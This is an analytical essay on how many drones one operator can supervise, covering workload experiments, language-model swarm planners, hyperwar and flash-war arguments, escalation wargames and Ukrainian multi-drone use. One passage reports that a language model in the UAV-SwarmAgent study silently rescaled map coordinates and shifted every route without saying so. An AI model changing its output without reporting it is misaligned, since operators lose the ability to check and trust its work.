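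The evidence from Adams and colleagues shows that short overloads did not stop the missions, but not whether the missions would have gone better with less overload. They did not compare a score for mission performance with workload, or repeat a mission with fewer vehicles.

The workload scores could also be too high or too low. Stress raises the heart rate, so a nervous commander standing still could appear to be doing heavy physical work. This probably inflated some of the scores on visitors' day. The visual estimate was a fixed average, so it could not rise when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter broke down on every shift, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on the meter's good readings. The commanders' own workload ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's.

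### How much of the pessimism survives

OFFSET contradicts the general claim that one person cannot usefully control several unmanned vehicles. The NATO study that Singer quoted had called this goal "improbable" at worst, but by 2021 individual trained operators were controlling more than 100 vehicles. They could do this because the vehicles navigated by themselves and an operator could set many of them to work with a single order.

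The results are consistent with the older experiments on divided attention. Both commanders named selecting individual vehicles as a cause of high workload. Moving a ground robot into exactly the right place to disable a target was another cause. One commander said that without automatic selection they were "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything at a higher level. A person with 100 robots still could not give close attention to many of them at once, as the fan-out calculations also imply.

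On visitors' day the commander used 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, but some were simulated, and they did not all need orders at the same time. As with the four-ship Predator, one person gave the orders, but it took more than one person to operate the vehicles. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the dispatcher and revived disabled aircraft, and a team member told the commander which plans and tasks to start.

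The exercise differed from combat mainly in its use of printed tags. A vehicle that read a tag could look up exactly what the tag represented, so nobody had to decide from poor video whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The CCAST team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the picture was poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one person can send 100 vehicles to search a town, but it provides little evidence about how many attacks that person could judge.

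### Losing track of individual aircraft

Operators who command a group may know how the mission is going without knowing what each aircraft is doing. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of awareness separately. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city. They saw the fleet on a 3D model of the city in a mixed-reality headset and could take manual control of any one drone.

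Three times in each seven-minute mission, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions about the mission, such as which building would be finished next, and about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why. The table gives the average awareness scores, where 1 is perfect.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
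| Awareness of the drones | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of the mission fell only slightly as the number of drones rose, but their awareness of the drones dropped sharply between five and ten. With five drones, they had time to improve the plan, for instance by sending one to finish a small building first, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alarms. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

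Larger fleets still inspected more points in total. Multiplying the average per drone by the number of drones gives about 198 points with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with 15. The average was lower at 15 partly because there were also too few points to go around. The buildings had 532, so if each point counted once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5. An employer who cared only about coverage might reasonably choose the largest fleet, but one who would be held responsible for a drone falling on a street might choose five, because the pilots knew much more about the condition of each aircraft with five.

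The experiment had only six pilots, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. Satellite-navigation faults also increased with the number of drones. That is realistic, but it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of more faults from the effect of having more aircraft to watch.

The size of a group may also change during a mission, as aircraft break down or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues studied this with 34 people recruited online. Each person watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying in a flock. One drone disappeared partway through, and the viewer had to say what colour it had been and rate the workload.

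How hard a clip felt depended partly on the flock people had just seen. They tended to rate the same number of drones as more work if the previous flock had been slightly larger than if it had been the same size, and as the same or less work if it had been slightly smaller. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences disappeared and accuracy began to change instead. People did worse after a large increase and better after a large decrease.

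A commander who loses two aircraft out of 12 may therefore not find the work easier at first, even though there are fewer to watch. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually where possible. However, their viewers gave no orders, so the results apply more to the effort of watching a group than to commanding one. Software could also report a missing drone automatically.

### When automation fails

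Poor awareness of individual aircraft matters most when one needs rescuing, because the operator must first work out what went wrong. *FleetScape* was designed to make this easier. When a drone was selected, an early version automatically centred the model on it, rotated the model and followed the drone. Pilots found that this made them lose sight of the rest of the mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom.

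Even with better displays, the operator has limited time. When a drone lost satellite navigation, one pilot would fly it by hand to a more open space and then restart the automatic mission. The software allowed manual control of only one drone at a time, so the others carried on by themselves or held their position if they had a serious fault. Leaving them alone was safe in a simulator where nobody shot at them and the wind was not strong enough to bring them down.

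The CCAST team faced a harder case on 17 November 2021, when gusts reached 28 miles an hour. The commander started a mission at 13:31, but the display did not show where the vehicles were. Almost at once, aircraft of one older type began falling from the sky. Colleagues were asking for a recall, but the commander could not send orders until the display was working again. The first recall attempts came at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch.

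Delegation had made it easy to launch many aircraft with one order, but recovering them was harder because the failure that created the emergency also removed the means of dealing with it. If somebody had foreseen the problem, they could have programmed each aircraft to start its own recall when it detected dangerous wind, without relying on the display.

Operators can also become distracted when they have little to do for long periods. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, the participants were distracted for almost half the time.

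Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best, who scored 1 percent below the top performer, checked the system at regular intervals and let his attention wander in between. This worked because a short delay did little harm, but the same habit would be dangerous for someone who had 30 seconds to veto an attack.

The Fort Campbell data cannot show how serious boredom would be for the commander of a large swarm. No workload score was low enough to count as underload, but the commanders were in a demanding exercise with frequent breakdowns. A more reliable swarm on a quiet patrol would give its commander less to do. Reducing workload is therefore not always an improvement, especially if the commander must be ready to take over at short notice.

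### Missions from a single sentence

The newest delegation systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn ordinary speech or writing into a plan, so the operator no longer has to find the right play in a menu. If the model's new plan is sound, this could help when events do not fit the prepared plan, as happened to the CCAST commanders.

Some of these systems have been tested with people. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), operators completed missions in an average of 463 seconds when they gave instructions in ordinary language, compared with 1,295 seconds when they had to write them as code. Their workload ratings also fell, and 94 percent of the missions succeeded. Operators stayed involved, for example by telling the swarm to avoid an area after a weather warning. But writing code is a slow way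 to give commands in an emergency, so beating it doesn't show that language is better than a well-designed menu and map.

In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one operator in charge of 40 simulated robots at a burning chemical plant. Language models often produce plans with steps that are in the wrong order or that no robot can carry out. The researchers therefore wrote the mission's rules in formal logic and used them to limit the task sequences the model could choose. A separate program then assigned each step to suitable robots.

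When a drone found a fire, for example, the system produced two ways to put it out and chose the better one. In another case it planned to smother burning gas with a metal mesh. A drone searched for a mesh for two minutes and found none, so the system switched to water. Over 11 minutes it divided 41 tasks into 155 smaller steps. Chen and colleagues report that their method reduced operator interventions by 77 percent and a physiological measure of stress by 49 percent.

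The operator still made 140 inputs during the 11-minute mission, or about one every five seconds. Most involved perception, such as identifying or confirming something a robot had seen. The software had taken over much of the planning, but the operator was doing the kind of work that the printed tags had removed from OFFSET. In a war, this work would include telling soldiers from civilians, and an operator with only five seconds for each judgement could easily make mistakes.

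Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, tested software alone. They gave it a one-sentence request, such as to check some houses because one might be on fire. A language model marked places to inspect on an old aerial map, and a fixed program divided those places among up to five simulated drones. A smaller model then examined each drone's pictures. The system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions (96 percent).

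Sautenkov and colleagues used the fixed program because, in an earlier version, the language model wrote its own code for the routes, and one model changed the scale of the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The operator can look at the planned points on a map before the drones leave, but the study had no human participants, so it could not find out how often people would notice such an error.

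A successful mission could also leave the operator with many pictures to check. A mission counted as successful if at least one of the pictures the software reported showed the incident. The median mission produced 37 pictures, and in the forest-fire missions typically only 57 percent of them showed the fire. At ten seconds per picture, a person would need just over six minutes to check 37 pictures, nearly as long as the flight itself, which takes about six and a half minutes with three drones. The operator can start the mission with one sentence, but sorting out false alarms may take up the time saved on planning.

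Each extra drone also saved less time than the one before. Flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, and half of the greatest possible saving came from the second drone alone. Every drone had to travel to the area and back, however many shared the work. An operator who could supervise five drones might therefore do nearly as well with two or three, and have fewer to monitor.

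Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, propose stricter limits on what language models may do. In their system, a language model translates the operator's wishes into a form other software can use but makes no decision that affects safety. A separate program checks every important action against fixed limits and can refuse it. The operator approves important actions and can override the system. Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that makes the system, and report that it has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft in simulation.

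A check of this kind can stop an aircraft from entering closed airspace or flying too close to another, because a programmer can write those limits as numbers. It is much harder to write a rule for recognising a civilian or for deciding how much risk to bystanders a target justifies. The software can therefore relieve the operator of many routine approvals, but it leaves the decisions that take a person the longest.

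## The argument for war at machine speed and its critics, from 2014

Several writers argue that war will become too fast for people to decide whom to attack. Adams had made a similar forecast in 2001, before most of the machines existed. In 2014 the Pentagon launched its Third Offset strategy, which sought an advantage over China and Russia through artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Writers soon revived the forecast in three main versions, called "hyperwar", the "battlefield singularity" and "flash war". In all three, machines act faster than people can decide. The versions differ on how much of war this will affect and whether armed forces should want it.

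### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, set out their idea of hyperwar in a 2017 magazine article. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) reports that the article described swarms of autonomous weapons fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from Husain and Allen's book on the subject, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines would make thousands of decisions without further human input.

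People can make only so many decisions before they need rest. Software costs little to copy, so Husain and Allen foresee an almost unlimited supply of decision-making at every level from tactics to strategy. They also expect machines to coordinate better. A small force can beat a larger one if it concentrates at one point before the enemy can reinforce it, and machines could gather for such a strike, carry it out and scatter much faster than human commanders could arrange it.

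According to this argument, shots, battles and even campaigns become too fast for human decisions. The argument is stronger for shots and battles than for campaigns, because concentrating drones against a ship has a clear goal, while a campaign also requires someone to decide what is worth fighting for. Using many copies of one program also has a drawback, because if the program mistakes fishing boats for landing craft, a thousand copies will probably make the same mistake at once.

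Allen and Husain wanted the United States to prepare for hyperwar and saw opportunities in it. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, they expected rich countries with small populations to gain influence, because autonomous weapons make the number of soldiers matter less. In *AI Will Change War* (2021), they urged the United States to reorganise to adopt safer, more explainable AI and keep its lead. Husain had a commercial interest in this advice because he ran an AI company, which also published the book.

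### The battlefield singularity

Elsa Kania, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, found a similar idea in Chinese military writing. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), she reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a point at which the human mind could no longer keep up with combat. Commanders would keep the final authority but not take part in every decision, which would put them "on the loop" instead of "in the loop".

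In this account, the battle itself becomes too fast for human decisions. People would remain planners, administrators and commanders, while machines did most of the fighting. The PLA writers mostly predicted this change, but they also hoped to exploit it. Kania describes a military that had fallen behind in the previous wave of information technology and feared doing so again.

Much of their confidence came after the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. The PLA held high-level seminars on the result, and one Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But in Go, unlike in war, both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and neither player can deceive the other about where the stones are.

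Kania was careful about how much the writing proved. The PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy, and she doubted that its officers agreed about taking people out of the loop. In the PLA's command culture, senior officers often distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass several ranks to direct a single unit. They might welcome machines that follow orders, or they might be as reluctant to delegate to software as they are to people.

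Later assessments strengthen these doubts. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said in the center's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) that none of the PLA's weapons then appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) adds that subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. If so, faster computers would give those leaders misleading information sooner.

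### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who worked with Kania at CNAS, fears a war that nobody chooses. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. The index then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in trading one important futures contract helped stop the fall. Adams had drawn a similar lesson from the crash of 1987.

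In a flash war, one side's weapons would react to the other's in ways that neither side had tested, because enemies hide their software from each other. Each weapon might follow its program correctly and still help to start a battle. No outside authority can halt both armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. In Scharre's version of the claim, the escalation from a first incident to a serious fight becomes too fast for human decisions.

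In CNAS's *Future of Warfare* (2015), his testimony to a US Senate committee, Scharre named the race between speed of action and speed of decision-making as only one of six contests that he thought would shape war. He called machine intelligence "brittle" and expected the best results from people and machines working together, rather than from machines taking over all military thinking.

The comparison with markets has limits. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the flash crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Physical battles are also slowed by the need for drones to fly to their targets and by their limited ammunition. The closest military equivalent of a flash crash is probably a clash between computer programs, which don't have to travel to a target. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation distinguishes autonomous systems that have a physical body, such as drones,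 from those that don't. Its main example of the second kind operating at machine speed is software that responds to cyber or electronic attacks.

### Why both sides might remove the human delay

All three versions are more convincing if armed forces compete. A commander who would prefer to keep people in charge might still remove them for fear that the enemy will do so first. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), a person in or on the loop risks becoming a liability as reaction time shrinks.

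Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, keep armed drones near a disputed island. On each side, software takes two seconds to choose a target, and an officer then takes 60 seconds to approve the shot. Each government can keep the approval step or remove it.

| | Red keeps its officer | Red removes its officer |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps its officer** | Equal speed. Both sides can stop a false alarm. | Red fires a minute sooner. Only Blue can stop a false alarm. |
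| **Blue removes its officer** | Blue fires a minute sooner. Only Red can stop a false alarm. | Equal speed. Neither side can stop a false alarm. |

If the side that fires first destroys most of the other's drones, Blue does better without its officer. It fires a minute before Red if Red has kept its own officer, and avoids firing a minute after Red if Red has not. The same is true for Red. Once both have removed their officers, they have lost their protection against mistakes and neither is faster than the other.

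Suppose a Blue sensor mistakes a turning Red drone for one that is starting an attack. If the officers still decide whether to fire, nobody fires for the first minute, and by then the drone has turned away. Without them, Blue fires after two seconds and Red answers two seconds later. At that rate, the two sides fire 30 shots in the first minute, before either officer would have finished considering the first one.

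A fast exchange may also be hard to stop. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, argues that if one side holds its fire to signal restraint, the other side's software may treat the pause as an opening and attack harder. Laird also expects the fear of a sudden machine attack to tempt governments to strike first. CNAS (2021) similarly warns that people could lose control of escalation, even if competition made it seem necessary to hand decisions to machines.

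The example assumes that a minute's delay decides the outcome. If the two groups of drones are an hour's flight apart, waiting for the officers is almost no disadvantage. A side that can survive the first attack and still strike back also gains less by hurrying. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, applies this reasoning to nuclear powers. The more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it should be to use AI in dangerous ways.

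The same article gives other reasons for restraint. Armed forces want weapons that work, so they test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. But it also describes a danger. If conventional war becomes very fast, a nuclear power may fear losing before it can make a considered decision. It might then plan to launch on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates to launch without further orders.

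Blue and Red would both be safer if they agreed to keep requiring an officer's approval, but this would be hard to verify. A satellite can count ships, but the approval step may be a software setting that Red can change in a moment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a more modest agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It could help both governments recognise an accident afterwards, though it would not show Blue how Red had set its software.

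### What the RAND wargame found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame to examine whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems.

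In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also chose different levels of autonomy for their systems to show resolve and commitment. Handing more control to machines can work as a threat because it makes backing down harder. That also makes it dangerous, because the sender has less opportunity to correct the mistake if the other side misunderstands the signal.

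Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. The first point makes sense if an attacker expects a government to react more strongly to the death of its sailors than to the loss of a machine.

RAND called the report exploratory, and its evidence on escalation came from a single game. To isolate the effect of speed, the researchers would have had to repeat the crisis many times, with fast systems in some games and slower ones in others. The result of a game about future weapons also depends partly on assumptions about how those weapons would behave.

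The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, came closer to a controlled test by running crisis games as a randomised trial, which it reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. The level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose, and CSIS questioned the talk of flash wars. The result is good evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes leaders more aggressive. It is weaker evidence about flash war, in which weapons start fighting even if leaders want peace.

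Other research is also divided on whether unmanned systems escalate conflict. In wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players reacted less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Unmanned aircraft might therefore make a clash easier to contain, if people have time to choose a mild response. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics of Conflict Escalation* contrasts his findings with a report that expected automated systems to escalate conflict, but notes that the report was largely conceptual and lacked real cases.

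Misunderstandings can also arise at human speed. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a wargame about a South China Sea crisis in which both the United States and China deployed large unmanned forces. Even when the link works, remote operators perceive much less of a vessel's surroundings than a crew aboard would. They may misjudge an approaching ship no matter how much time they have to think.

More recent games use AI models as the players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a military crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. Their AI players did not at first escalate to war. League and Dawson called for controlled experiments because nobody yet knows what causes escalation when it does occur. War on the Rocks, discussing another such study in which the models had to reflect and forecast before they acted, warned against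 concluding that AI will inevitably make military decisions more dangerous. These games provide little evidence about the danger of speed, because they test what a model chooses, and a model could take an hour over each move and still choose war.

Some broader claims about AI and deterrence have little to do with reaction times either. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, saw "a great deal of hype", especially among people in the AI industry. One of her examples was the idea that a superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. Such an opportunity would depend on a large difference in power between two countries, and they could have months to see it coming.

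### Earlier forecasts that people would not matter

In *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, Herr (2015) pointed out that military planners had made this kind of forecast in the 1960s. The US Navy and Air Force expected radar and missiles to make close combat between fighters obsolete, so they largely stopped teaching the tactics for it and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. Over Vietnam, they lost one aircraft for every two they shot down.

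The Air Force responded by improving its missiles and aircraft, while the Navy founded the fighter school known as TOPGUN to give pilots realistic practice. Between 1970 and 1973 the Navy shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost, but the Air Force's ratio did not improve.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the services may have differed in more than training. It also shows only that the missiles of the 1960s could not replace skilled pilots. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no pilot can count on having in war.

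Several of Herr's other examples are now out of date. He noted that people working with chess programs could beat the best chess computers, and that Google's self-driving cars could not reliably find a traffic light unless programmers had told them where to look. He expected many such limitations to remain in 2030. Today the best chess programs gain nothing from a human partner, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic.

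His point about hacking has held up better. In one Pentagon wargame, players defending islands against an approaching fleet chose to attack the ships' computers and disable their engines. An autonomous ship would have nobody aboard to notice that its instruments were giving false readings. If hacking tools are as powerful as many forecasts assume, autonomy may become a weakness. Husain and Allen instead stress that an autonomous aircraft is less vulnerable to jamming because it does not need a constant link to a pilot. Both points can be true, and the better choice depends on whether the enemy is more likely to jam the link or hack the computer.

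Herr's best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would be much larger. Ground radars did not confirm the report, and he knew the new system could be wrong. He declared it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

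Petrov had independent evidence and enough time to think about it, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. His case is a strong argument for keeping time for human judgment where a mistake could start a nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns, however, that automation bias might keep a future officer from doubting a warning system as Petrov did.

### Prediction still needs judgment

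The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made a more general objection in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Machine learning makes prediction easier, but a decision also requires judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. In their view, easier prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable.

Suppose software estimates from video that a truck has a 90 percent chance of carrying rockets and a 10 percent chance of carrying a family. If a commander considers killing the family five times as bad as letting the rockets through, the expected benefit of firing is 0.9 and the expected harm is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the commander fires. If killing the family is 20 times as bad, the expected harm is 2, and the commander holds fire. The prediction is the same in both cases. A more powerful computer might change the 90 percent estimate, but how much the family's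 lives should count cannot be determined from the video.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where the data are good and people agree about the goal, as in defending a base against an incoming mortar round. They expect it to work badly where either condition is missing, and they point out that an enemy will try to undermine both. They therefore predict uncertainty and organisational friction rather than rapid robotic wars.

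Advocates of speed reasonably argue that a commander can make the judgment beforehand. The commander could set the value of 20 before the battle, and the software could apply it in a fraction of a second. This works as long as the battle resembles what the commander expected. If the truck stops beside a hospital, that number may no longer be right, and the software needs another rule or must be allowed to wait. Newer AI models can take such details into account in ways a fixed rule cannot, but a government still has to decide whose priorities they should apply and who is responsible for the result.

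### What Boyd's loop rewards

Much of the writing on machine speed treats the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) as a race. Husain and Allen define hyperwar by the speed of the cycle. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* calls compressing the loop "inevitable and necessary". The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to zero, but that the cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. The article accepts that people should make most of the decisions that matter, including those in planning and intelligence.

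John Boyd's later work supports a different reading. In a 1987 briefing he called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main point of effort. By orientation he meant how a person makes sense of a situation, using experience, culture and new information. Orientation influences what the person notices and can lead directly to an action without a separate decision. Someone who completes the cycle quickly but misunderstands the situation will only make the wrong move sooner.

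For example, if the crew of the USS Vincennes had gone through their decision cycle faster, they would only have shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed its passengers sooner. Captain Rogers needed to understand the situation better, and knowing the aircraft's correct altitude might have helped.

Boyd did, however, advise commanders to operate at a faster tempo than their opponents, so that the enemy's picture of events was always out of date. If two sides understand a situation equally well, the faster one has an advantage. Software can also improve orientation, as with the climb indicator that Crowe recommended.

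This is a problem for the division of labour in The Cipher Brief. If a computer does all the observing and orienting, the person who decides has only the machine's output to judge by, as the Patriot crews did. Checking that output would use up some of the time the software saved.

### Movement, supply and politics

Husain and Allen also expect autonomous forces to simplify supply. Robots would mainly need energy and ammunition, not food or medical evacuation, so a larger share of the force could fight. Herr pointed out that hundreds of people supported each drone mission, in jobs from analysis to maintenance. Machines may well need less support than soldiers, but a swarm needs support for many machines at once, as the battery changes at Fort Campbell showed.

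Faster decisions can speed up a campaign only so much, because forces still take time to move. Suppose a fleet's staff needs six hours to plan a voyage of 1,500 nautical miles, which takes 50 hours at 30 knots. If software produced the plan instantly, the total would fall by 11 percent, from 56 hours to 50, and a faster computer could not reduce it further.

Once the fleet is within range of an enemy, though, seconds may decide who survives, and a battle of a few minutes can decide the outcome of a campaign that takes months. The slowness of ships and supplies is therefore a good argument against the claim that whole campaigns will run at machine speed, but not against Scharre's flash war, which could start between forces already facing each other.

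Governments are slower still in deciding whether to send the fleet, what it should achieve and when to stop fighting. Laird worries that machines could fight faster than leaders can exchange messages and consider a way out. He cites the political scientist Alexander George, who saw a basic tension between commanders' desire to make operations as effective as possible and political leaders' need to keep control of events. Outpacing the enemy's decisions may simply win the battle against a weak opponent, but it could leave a nuclear power's leaders too little time to choose anything except escalation.

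Leaders can create more time for decisions only before the weapons start firing. In the example of Blue and Red, both governments would lose little by keeping their officers involved if they based their armed drones an hour's flight from the island.

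## One operator with several drones in Ukraine and in air forces, 2022 to 2026

At the front in Ukraine, each drone usually has at least one dedicated pilot. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers manually while watching live video from its camera. This leaves the pilot no attention for a second aircraft. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* explains that every drone needs its own pilot unless software coordinates the group.

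According to *Stronger together* (2026), even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a route programmed in advance. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering among the people who support each operator.

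Ukraine does not have enough people to give each drone its own pilot. Livingstone (2026) reported in *'We don't have infantry'* that frontline units often operated at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and that analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000 people. A unit with half its pilots can fly only half as many drones at once unless each pilot can control two.

### Jamming, cables and satellite links

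A radio-controlled drone receives commands from its pilot and sends video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone stops receiving commands or the pilot stops seeing where the drone is going. If a jammer blocks the satellite-navigation signal instead, the pilot may still be able to steer, but the autopilot can no longer determine the drone's position.

One remedy is to let the drone complete the attack by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with FPV drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. Operators flew them remotely. If the signal lagged or failed, software trained on pictures of the bombers took over and steered the drone to a weak point on the aircraft, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. People had chosen the bases and the type of target beforehand.

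Other remedies for jamming keep the pilot in control. Lasar's Group, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, has switched all its FPV drones to fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and carries signals that jammers cannot reach. In LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026), an officer in the unit, call sign Phoenix, said that a radio-controlled drone might hit its target on the third or fourth attempt, but one with a cable was guaranteed to hit it on the first. The unit controls its larger bombers through Starlink satellites, which makes them nearly immune to Russian jamming, according to DroneXL (2026).

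Jamming alone therefore does not force an army to give up manual control. But a cable does not ease the shortage of pilots, because somebody still has to fly the drone all the way. Phoenix also said cable had become expensive and scarce, with demand dozens of times what Chinese factories could supply. Software that navigates without a constant link can help with both problems, which explains much of its appeal in Ukraine.

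Reaction time matters less for most of these missions. A pilot can react fast enough to fly a bomber to its target, but the flight occupies the pilot for 25 minutes. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard described an exception in *Stronger together*, saying that group control had helped to stop massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. Lorenz Meier, who runs the drone-software company Auterion, told The Droning Company that the modern sequence of finding and attacking a target is "too fast for manual coordination", though his company sells an alternative to manual coordination.

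### Group control for cargo

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes a system already in use at the front:

1. The operator marks an area on a map.
2. Software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide.
3. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation.
4. The operator switches to a drone with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

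This is supervisory control for most of the flight and manual control for the last few minutes. The ministry calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, but it also says they keep their bearings "thanks to secure communications". If so, the drones need a link to navigate and the operator needs one to fly them by hand, so the system may resist jamming well but is not invulnerable to it.

One of the first units to use the system regularly was the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion that flies cargo to soldiers at the front. The ministry credits the system with doubling the battalion's deliveries within a month. The result comes from real missions, but the ministry does not say how many deliveries the battalion made before or after, how many drones were in a group, or how many people worked on them.

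Suppose the battalion went from 50 deliveries a month to 100. If it had the same drones and operators throughout, each operator made twice as many deliveries on average. If it also received twice as many drones and operators, the software might have contributed nothing. Clearer weather, a closer supply point or an unusually bad month beforehand could also explain part of the increase. To separate these causes, the ministry would need to publish deliveries per operator and per drone, along with losses, preferably with figures from a similar battalion without the software.

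Even a reliable figure for cargo would be of little use for judging attacks. A parcel that arrives five minutes late is still useful, and the people at the destination want it to arrive, whereas the target of an attack may drive away or shoot back.

### One pilot and five bombers

Lasar's Group uses a similar method for attacks. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported in August 2026 that the unit assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The targets are 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. Route-planning software handles the journey, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up the strike. The one-to-five ratio counts only the pilot. The article describes a combat unit's practice but gives no figures for how many raids used all five bombers or how those raids turned out.

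If each of the five bombers needs two minutes of manual control at the end of a 25-minute flight, they must arrive at least two minutes apart. The first can arrive at minute 25 and the others at minutes 27, 29, 31 and 33, so the pilot finishes at minute 35. Launching them two minutes apart is enough if they all fly at the same speed.

The bombers may not arrive on schedule. One that flies 10 percent slower than planned reaches its target almost three minutes late. If the first bomber is two minutes late, it arrives at minute 27, together with the second. The pilot guides one of them while the other circles until minute 29. The third arrives at that moment, so it has to circle too, as do the fourth and fifth when they arrive. The pilot finishes at minute 37.

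A little slack prevents this. With three minutes between arrivals, the bombers are due at minutes 25, 28, 31, 34 and 37. If the first is three minutes late and arrives with the second, one of them waits two minutes, the third waits one, and the fourth doesn't wait. But the last strike ends at minute 39 instead of minute 35.

Circling uses battery power and gives the defenders more time to shoot. The alternatives are to send one bomber home, have a second pilot ready, or let software release the bombs. The example also assumes that the pilot understands each new scene immediately. If the pilot takes half a minute to find the target on the screen, each bomber needs two and a half minutes, so the gaps between bombers have to be longer.

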